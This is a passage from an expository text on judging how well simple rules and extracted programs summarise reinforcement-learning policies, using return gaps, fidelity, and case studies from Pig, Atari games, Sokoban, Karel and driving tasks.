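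A rule with too few thresholds can easily look as if it lacks a variable, so it is worth adding thresholds before adding variables. The nine-clause cart-pole list described earlier lost more than half the return, and dividing the same variables into three ranges instead of two recovered nearly all of it.

Mixed choices at a leaf could be deliberate randomisation, noise or the effect of a missing variable, like the footsteps in the two-door game. The type of task helps distinguish these. *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018) points out that the best play usually involves randomisation when players move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, but usually doesn't when they take turns. If a network mixes its actions in a turn-based game where both players see everything, this is probably noise.

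Ordinary test episodes can miss a mistake that the rule makes in a rare state. A mistake that loses 100 points in one episode out of 1,000 adds only 0.1 points to the average gap, and a test of 200 episodes will probably miss it. Starting every episode in the dangerous state reveals the mistake quickly, but exaggerates its effect on the average. Its actual contribution to the gap is the loss multiplied by the fraction of normal episodes that reach that state.

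### Pig: a rule that ignores the score

Pig is a two-player dice game won by the first player to reach 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls one die as many times as they like. Rolls of 2 to 6 add to the turn total, but a 1 ends the turn and the player loses that total. A player who chooses to stop, or "hold", adds the turn total to their score.

A popular rule is to hold at 20. It maximises the points from a single turn, as a short calculation shows. With a turn total of *k*, another roll gains 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points or loses *k*, each with probability 1/6:

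average change = (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 − *k*)/6 = (20 − *k*)/6

Rolling therefore gains points on average until the total reaches 20. The rule earns about 8.14 points per turn.

The aim of the game is to win, however, and the best way to do that depends on the score. Let *P*(*i*, *j*, *k*) be the chance of winning for a player who has banked *i* points, faces an opponent with *j* and has a turn total of *k*. The best policy takes whichever action has the higher chance:

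hold: 1 − *P*(*j*, *i* + *k*, 0)

roll: [1 − *P*(*j*, *i*, 0) + *P*(*i*, *j*, *k* + 2) + … + *P*(*i*, *j*, *k* + 6)]/6

*P* equals 1 once *i* + *k* reaches 100. There are 505,000 combinations of the three numbers. Todd Neller solved the equations by computer, starting from arbitrary values and recalculating them until they stopped changing, and Crocce and Mordecki later found a method that avoids this repetition. When both players play perfectly, the first player wins 53.1 per cent of games.

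This policy can stand in for the network, if a win counts as a return of 1. *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) reports that a player who holds at 20 and goes first wins 47.8 per cent of games against a perfect opponent. A perfect player going first would win 53.1 per cent, so the return gap is 5.3 percentage points. When going second, the player who holds at 20 wins 41.3 per cent and a perfect player would win 46.9 per cent, a gap of 5.6 points.

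The same article describes a case where the rule goes badly wrong. The opponent has 99 points, and the player has banked 78 and reached a turn total of 20. Under the rule, the player holds and has 98 points. The opponent then wins with any roll except a 1. If the opponent rolls a 1, the player rolls next and, with both players needing one successful roll, has a 6/7 chance of winning. So holding wins with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, or 14 per cent. Rolling again wins immediately with anything except a 1, so its chance is at least 83 per cent. Holding therefore lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 69 percentage points.

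When both players' scores are low, holding at 20 is close to the best play. Presser's *Pig Visualizations* shows that a perfect player never banks a first score below 21, even though another roll at exactly 20 gains nothing on average. The rule's mistakes are small at some combinations of the two scores and huge at others.

The next step is to add the scores to the rule. Neller and Presser (2010), in *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig*, looked for the simplest policy a person could use that comes close to perfect play. Their best one requires memorising three numbers:

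- If either player has 71 points or more, keep rolling until you win or roll a 1.
- Otherwise, hold at 21 plus an eighth of the opponent's lead.

A player who is 32 points behind holds at 25, and one who is 32 ahead holds at 17. The table compares this rule with three others.

| Rule | Scores it uses | Disadvantage against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 20 | Neither | 8% |
| Hold at 25 | Neither | 4.2% |
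| Aim to reach 100 in four scoring turns | Own | 3.3% |
| Race from 71, otherwise keep pace | Both | 0.9% |

(The 8 per cent does not match the win rates given above, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

Moving the threshold from 20 to 25 removes nearly half of the disadvantage, so part of the problem was a badly placed threshold. Taking account of the player's own score reduces the disadvantage a little further. The rule that uses both players' scores removes almost four fifths of what was left after moving the threshold. The rules differ in other ways too, but the two ideas in the best one, racing near the end and taking more risks when behind, both depend on the two players' scores.

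The remaining 0.9 per cent comes from details that three numbers cannot describe. The exact boundary between rolling and holding is a wavy, irregular surface, and Neller and Presser describe perfect play as "beyond human potential to memorize and apply". The short rule omits most of the surface's shape with very little loss.

### Memory of earlier events

A Pig player can see everything that matters, but in other tasks the right action depends on something that happened earlier, and a rule based only on the current observation can't choose that action reliably. A recurrent network handles such tasks by keeping a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The numbers have no obvious meaning, so whoever writes the rule can't simply read off which events they record.

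Koul and colleagues found a way to turn such a network into a finite-state machine. This is a diagram with a limited number of memory states, each labelled with an action, and arrows that show which state comes next after each observation. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network and save its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the observations, to compress each list of numbers into a few units and then reconstruct it. Each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1, so four units allow 3⁴ = 81 patterns.
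3. Insert the small networks into the original, so that everything it remembers or observes has to pass through them. If the return falls, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the result and record which memory pattern follows which. Each pattern becomes a state in the diagram.
5. Merge states that are equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next.

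The method was first tested on tasks where the kind of memory needed was already known. In each task, the agent had to name which of four hidden modes was active. In one version, the current observation was enough. In another, observations were useless and the agent had to count steps. A third required both observations and counting. One extracted machine scored 98 per cent and the rest were perfect. The machines also correctly showed which kind of memory each network used.

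The method also worked on Atari games. A machine with three memory states and ten kinds of observation played Pong perfectly, choosing each action from the current observation alone. The machine for Bowling played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found these small machines hard to interpret. Step 5 merges all logically equivalent states, so a single state could cover screens that looked completely different to a person. They went back to the large, unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

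They then tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed all but one branch and ran the machine again. This is the reverse of adding a branch to a rule and measuring the gain. The table shows one machine for each of five tasks.

| Task | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Return | Return after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
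| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point from their machines for all seven Atari games they studied without losing any return. The pruned machines play a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen. This works because the games were deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same result. The lunar lander machine needed nearly all its decision points. The approach also became harder to use as tasks became more random.

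Earlier researchers highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced an Atari network's actions and drew conclusions about its strategy. The pruning test casts doubt on such conclusions because the Space Invaders network responded to the screen at 102 points, but none of those responses was necessary for its score.

The return may reveal little about how a policy uses memory. In Pong, the merged machine chooses its actions from the current screen alone. One of the unmerged machines has 383 states and no decision points, so its actions depend only on its place in the sequence. Both score a perfect 21. In a game that always unfolds in the same way, the time elapsed and the picture on the screen carry the same information. To find out which one the network relies on, a researcher would have to separate the two, for instance by changing the ball's position partway through a game.

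### Planning ahead

A network plans if it computes where different actions would lead before choosing one. A flowchart can copy the resulting choices in familiar situations without doing this computation, but it will tend to fail when a small change to the situation alters what happens many steps later.

Sokoban is a good game for studying planning because the player must push boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a network trained on Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure built in. *Searching for Goals* summarises their work as showing that the network had developed a form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Evidence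 of search from inside the network is stronger than evidence from its moves, because a long list of learned reactions could produce many of the same moves. A faithful summary of this network would have to include a search procedure, and a simple rule that checks a few nearby squares would leave out the main thing the network does.

*Searching for Goals* reports on a network that apparently does not plan in this way. The network has about 5 million parameters and plays Craftax, a survival and exploration game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes, which are fitted weighted sums of the numbers inside the network, predicted its current goal accurately. Probes that used only the network's input were accurate too, because the player's surroundings and possessions usually make the next goal obvious. Using the probes to change the network's internal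 activity also failed to redirect the network.

Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the network to pursue other goals, such as killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. The study interprets the network as a set of reflexes tied to particular goals, with no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. If so, a list of conditions and reactions could summarise it well. However, linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so failing to find a plan here is weaker evidence than finding one in Sokoban.

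A study of foraging, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, falls between these cases. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks to survive in a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and it sees only its immediate surroundings. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new landscape. Training the networks to track their own position as well made their behaviour more complex and improved survival in the largest landscapes.

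The agents began each life by making loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction. Later they mostly travelled straight between patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choice of patch and found that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches that had supplied plenty of food, but no single factor explained the choice. Agents without memory could not survive for long, so a rule that ignored the history of the patches would probably have a large return gap.

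A decoder trained on the network's memory accurately predicted the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which is the evidence for planning. The network may have already planned its route, but an agent that heads for the best patch it remembers would also be predictable, without ever comparing routes. The control from the Craftax study would help here. If a decoder given only the agent's location, direction of travel and past visits did just as well, the network's memory would not need to contain a plan to explain the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell planning from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone.

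Another test would be to write a rule that goes to the patch with the best combination of recent visits and past food, then measure how long an agent following it survives. If the rule did as well as the network, planning would not be needed to explain the return, though the network might still plan. If it did worse, the hybrid method could show whether the losses came at moments when looking ahead would help, such as when a lake blocks the direct route.

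### When the missing structure earns little

A rule may leave out real features of the policy that are not worth adding. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) summarises a small network that swings a pendulum up and balances it. The method starts with a short program and repeatedly edits parts of it to match the network's actions more closely, including in states that the program itself reaches.

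After four rounds, it had found a program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. The formula looks strange, because it takes the cosine of an exponential of a number that is nearly always 1 or −1. Working out those two cases turns it into a flowchart with one question. With θ as the angle from upright and ω as the speed of rotation:

- If ω + e^(2 cos θ) is greater than 1, apply a torque of −0.91 sin θ.
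- Otherwise, apply a torque of 0.93 sin θ.

Near the top, the answer is yes unless the pendulum is moving very fast in one direction, and the torque pushes it back towards upright.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 tokens, counting every function and every function input. It resembled the network more closely, but it performed only slightly better and was much harder to read. The short program is clearly the better choice for running the pendulum. The long one is mainly useful for predicting the torque the network will apply in a particular position.

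## What a small gap does and does not show

The short pendulum program balances the pendulum nearly as well as the network, but a small return gap is not enough to show that the program explains the network. The gap measures only the difference between the two policies' returns under one set of conditions.

### What a small gap supports

A small gap shows that the rule is good enough for the task as measured. If a rule that uses three features earns as much as a network that takes the whole screen as input, those three features contain enough information to earn that return. An engineer building a cheaper controller then knows which sensors are enough. The network may still use other features, or use the same ones differently.

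A rule also makes predictions that people can check. If it never uses the opponent's position, changing that position should not affect what the network does. *RevengeBench* (2026) sets up a competitive test of this kind. The method reconstructs a policy's code from its behaviour, and a challenger then writes a strategy to beat the policy. The challenger sees the reconstructed code, the true source code, or no information about the policy. If the reconstruction is faithful, the challenger should win about as often with it as with the true code. A reconstruction could match the policy's return against ordinary opponents and still fail this test if it lacks the weakness that makes the policy exploitable.

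### Equal returns from different behaviour

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes trained decision-tree agents that averaged 2,777 points without completing the levels. A human player scored 3,035, presumably by climbing. Using such a tree to summarise the human's play would give a normalised gap of only 0.09.

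The best response is to report fidelity as well, which would be low here because the tree punches where the person climbs. But harmless disagreements can also lower fidelity, so the author still has to check where the two policies differ. Measuring the intended outcome directly also helps. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the new trees completed every level.

### Failures hidden in an average

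Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, trained 15 networks to drive a simulated car out of a parking space, then tested each from 100 starting positions. The networks succeeded in 86 per cent of these trials, but only six of the 15 succeeded every time. A rule could have the same average success rate as one of the other nine networks and fail from completely different positions.

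Even a perfect test record leaves room for a rare disaster. A policy that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

In a small task with known probabilities, a researcher can avoid this problem with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact chance of failure over every possible course of an episode. In larger tasks, the most practical substitute is to start test episodes in dangerous states.

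### The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues also found a case in Pong where high scores hid a serious weakness. Their agents receive a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree. The trees averaged 17.2 points out of a possible 21, compared with 16.4 for ordinary networks that saw the screen.

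The researchers traced one decision and found that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

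To test this, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Both the trees and the screen-based networks dropped to about the level of random play, which averages −20.7. They then removed the opponent from the trees' inputs and retrained the trees. The new trees averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described a possible case of this weakness in a custom version of Pong. Networks seemed to learn better policies against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only as the ball approached. The paper suggested that the networks were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue, which made them unsuitable for playing against people.

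A network might fail against an invisible opponent simply because it has never seen a screen with one paddle. A more informative test keeps the opponent's paddle visible but breaks the link between its movement and the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. They tested networks trained by six algorithms.

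| Training algorithm | Score in ordinary Pong | Score when the opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The frozen opponent should make the game easier. In a study of 15 Atari games, about 130 people each played one game and a modified version of it. Their average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the games, including Pong. The IMPALA networks' scores dropped only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. Their scores on the ordinary game would not have predicted this, since they were about half those of most of the networks that collapsed but higher than that of C51, which also collapsed.

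Return in the ordinary game could not have revealed the problem, because following the opponent's paddle earns about as much as following the ball. If someone had offered the retrained tree, which cannot see the opponent, as a summary of the screen-based network, the return gap would have been 16.4 − 17.5 = −1.1, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. A reader would have wrongly concluded that the network follows the ball. Fidelity measured in ordinary games might not have helped much, since the two policies would usually move the same way. Maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the networks' choices were also misleading, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

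The readable tree suggested what to test, but it summarised a different network. Only the experiments with the opponent showed that the screen-based networks also depended on the paddle.

Searching for a simple rule can lead to the same mistake. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for short formulas that describe how Pong itself works. From about 8,000 recorded steps, their method produced a formula in which the opponent's speed equals the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, but the simpler formula was right almost all the time. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the opponent's movement changes with it.

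Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem during training. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recordings of a Pong agent that constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, although it needs neither to win. The paper's training method, which is based on causal reasoning, produced a policy that tracks the ball instead. The method also outperformed the standard version of the same algorithm in all 12 Atari games tested.

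Similar weaknesses occur in many other games. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games so that researchers can easily change their rules. They trained networks on 15 of the games, and the networks scored worse under most of the changes, including some that made a game easier. They warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean the network had learned a shortcut.

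Readable agents have this problem too. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, colour changes barely affected decision trees that used object positions. The trees lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in nine of 15 games, but much more in some of the others.

### Identical behaviour from different networks

Two policies may still behave differently in new conditions even if one matches the other with perfect fidelity. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) calculated the best policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to copy it, each with different random starting weights, and used a model checker to find every state each network could reach. Eighty-two behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Any one of these 82 would summarise any other with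 no return gap and 100 per cent fidelity.

The researchers then gave five of these networks more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Network 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
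| Network 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number of completed jobs is one of the networks' ten inputs, so the longer task probably gave them values that never occurred in training. With six or seven jobs, a majority vote is safer than choosing one of the five networks at random. With eight jobs, the vote always fails, although network 2 sometimes succeeds.

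The networks must therefore compute their actions differently, even though they behaved the same in the original task. Gross and colleagues also measured each network's sensitivity to each input. Some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were more sensitive to position. This is weaker evidence, because sensitivity maps had been misleading in Pong and because the published rankings have the same five inputs at the top.

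No single flowchart can describe how all 82 networks reach their decisions, but many readers only need to know what a network will do. They can use any accurate rule to predict this for a five-job shift, but for a six-job shift they would have to test the network on that shift or study its internals, as researchers did with the Sokoban network.

A high return is also weak evidence that an agent has an accurate internal model of its task. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) studied five agents that learn to predict the game and practise inside their own predictions. When tested separately, the prediction models were much weaker than the agents' play suggested. The same mismatch was widespread across 26 Atari games.

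### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Several studies have claimed that short programs perform better than networks in new conditions. If so, a return gap measured only in the training conditions understates how useful the program is. Some early evidence comes from Verma and colleagues, whose racing programs were slower than the networks but handled unfamiliar tracks better.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. The original reward at each moment was

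β × *v* cos θ − |*v* sin θ| − *v*|*d*|

with β = 1. Here *v* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the others penalise drifting sideways and driving off centre. They halved β, which makes speed less valuable relative to staying on course, and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The figures for programs and original networks come from Verma and colleagues' experiments, with three of each.

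| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 networks finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

Most of the cautious networks that learned their training track could also drive on new ones, and on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen they were faster than the programs. But only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and four of 15 Aalborg. Four successes out of four are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent.

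The second comparison used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. Trivedi and colleagues reported in 2021 that programs trained on small grids did better than networks on grids of 100 by 100 squares. However, the programs received information only about the robot's immediate surroundings, while one type of network received the entire grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local information as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action helps because the robot's surroundings can look the same whether it is climbing or descending a staircase. Each cell below gives the average return on small grids, then on large ones.

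| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network with a local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network scored perfectly on large grids in four of the five tasks. With only a local view, a network can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid has many more accidental patterns to learn. But a local view is not enough by itself. Trivedi and colleagues had also tried a network with a local view and a built-in memory, which was harder to train and did poorly.

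In the parking task, the programs are small state machines that switch between manoeuvres, such as driving forwards to the left and reversing to the right. In testing, where the space was tighter than in training, the programs' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent and the networks' from 86 to 18 per cent. The programs lost much less, but the networks still succeeded slightly more often. Two of 30 programs solved every test position, compared with none of 15 networks. This difference is weak evidence, because if each network had the same chance as a program of solving every position, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 15 did.

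Rajabpour and colleagues propose harder tests in which an agent needs a kind of memory that networks struggle to learn. In a maze with few walls, where following a wall no longer works, a language model wrote a program that performs breadth-first search, exploring outwards from the start and keeping a queue of squares to visit next. The program solved every maze tested, including ones five times as wide as those used to develop it. A network with memory averaged 0.09 on the original size and 0.11 on the larger one. This network had failed to learn the task, so the result provides little evidence about how well networks generalise. The search also assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, and the program came from a single run.

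Much of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from their limited inputs and slower driving, which networks can have too. Generalising better also doesn't make a program a better summary of the network it imitates. Someone using one of the racing programs to predict how its network would drive on E-Road would expect the network to finish the lap, but the networks crashed.

### When the rule earns more than the network

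A negative return gap means that the rule acts differently from the network in some states and that, on balance, its choices there earn more return. A gap far below zero is therefore evidence that the rule describes the network poorly, just as a large positive gap is.

One explanation is that the rule has removed noise, as in the two-door game, where the gap disappears if the network always takes its most probable action. But whether randomness is harmful depends on the conditions. If the guard stayed put only 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, the network's occasional departures from the rule would become its best choices, and the gap would change from −0.57 to +0.57.

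Another explanation is that the network was poorly trained. In Karel's StairClimber task on small grids, the network with a built-in memory averaged 0.13 and the program 1.00, a gap of −0.87. The simple network also averaged 1.00, so the gap disappeared with a network that was easier to train. (The programs in this study did not imitate the networks, so the gap here is between two separately trained policies.)

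In Kangaroo, the decision trees averaged 2,777 points, about 2,000 more than a screen-based network trained on the same 20 million frames, which averaged 790. But they scored more than 10,000 points below the PPO networks that Blüml and colleagues trained for 200 million frames, which scored 13,525. The two groups used different network designs and settings, so the extra training may not account for all of the difference between the networks' scores.

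A negative gap can also come from a fault in the policy that readers would want to know about, such as the maze-solving network's tendency to head for the corner instead of the cheese.
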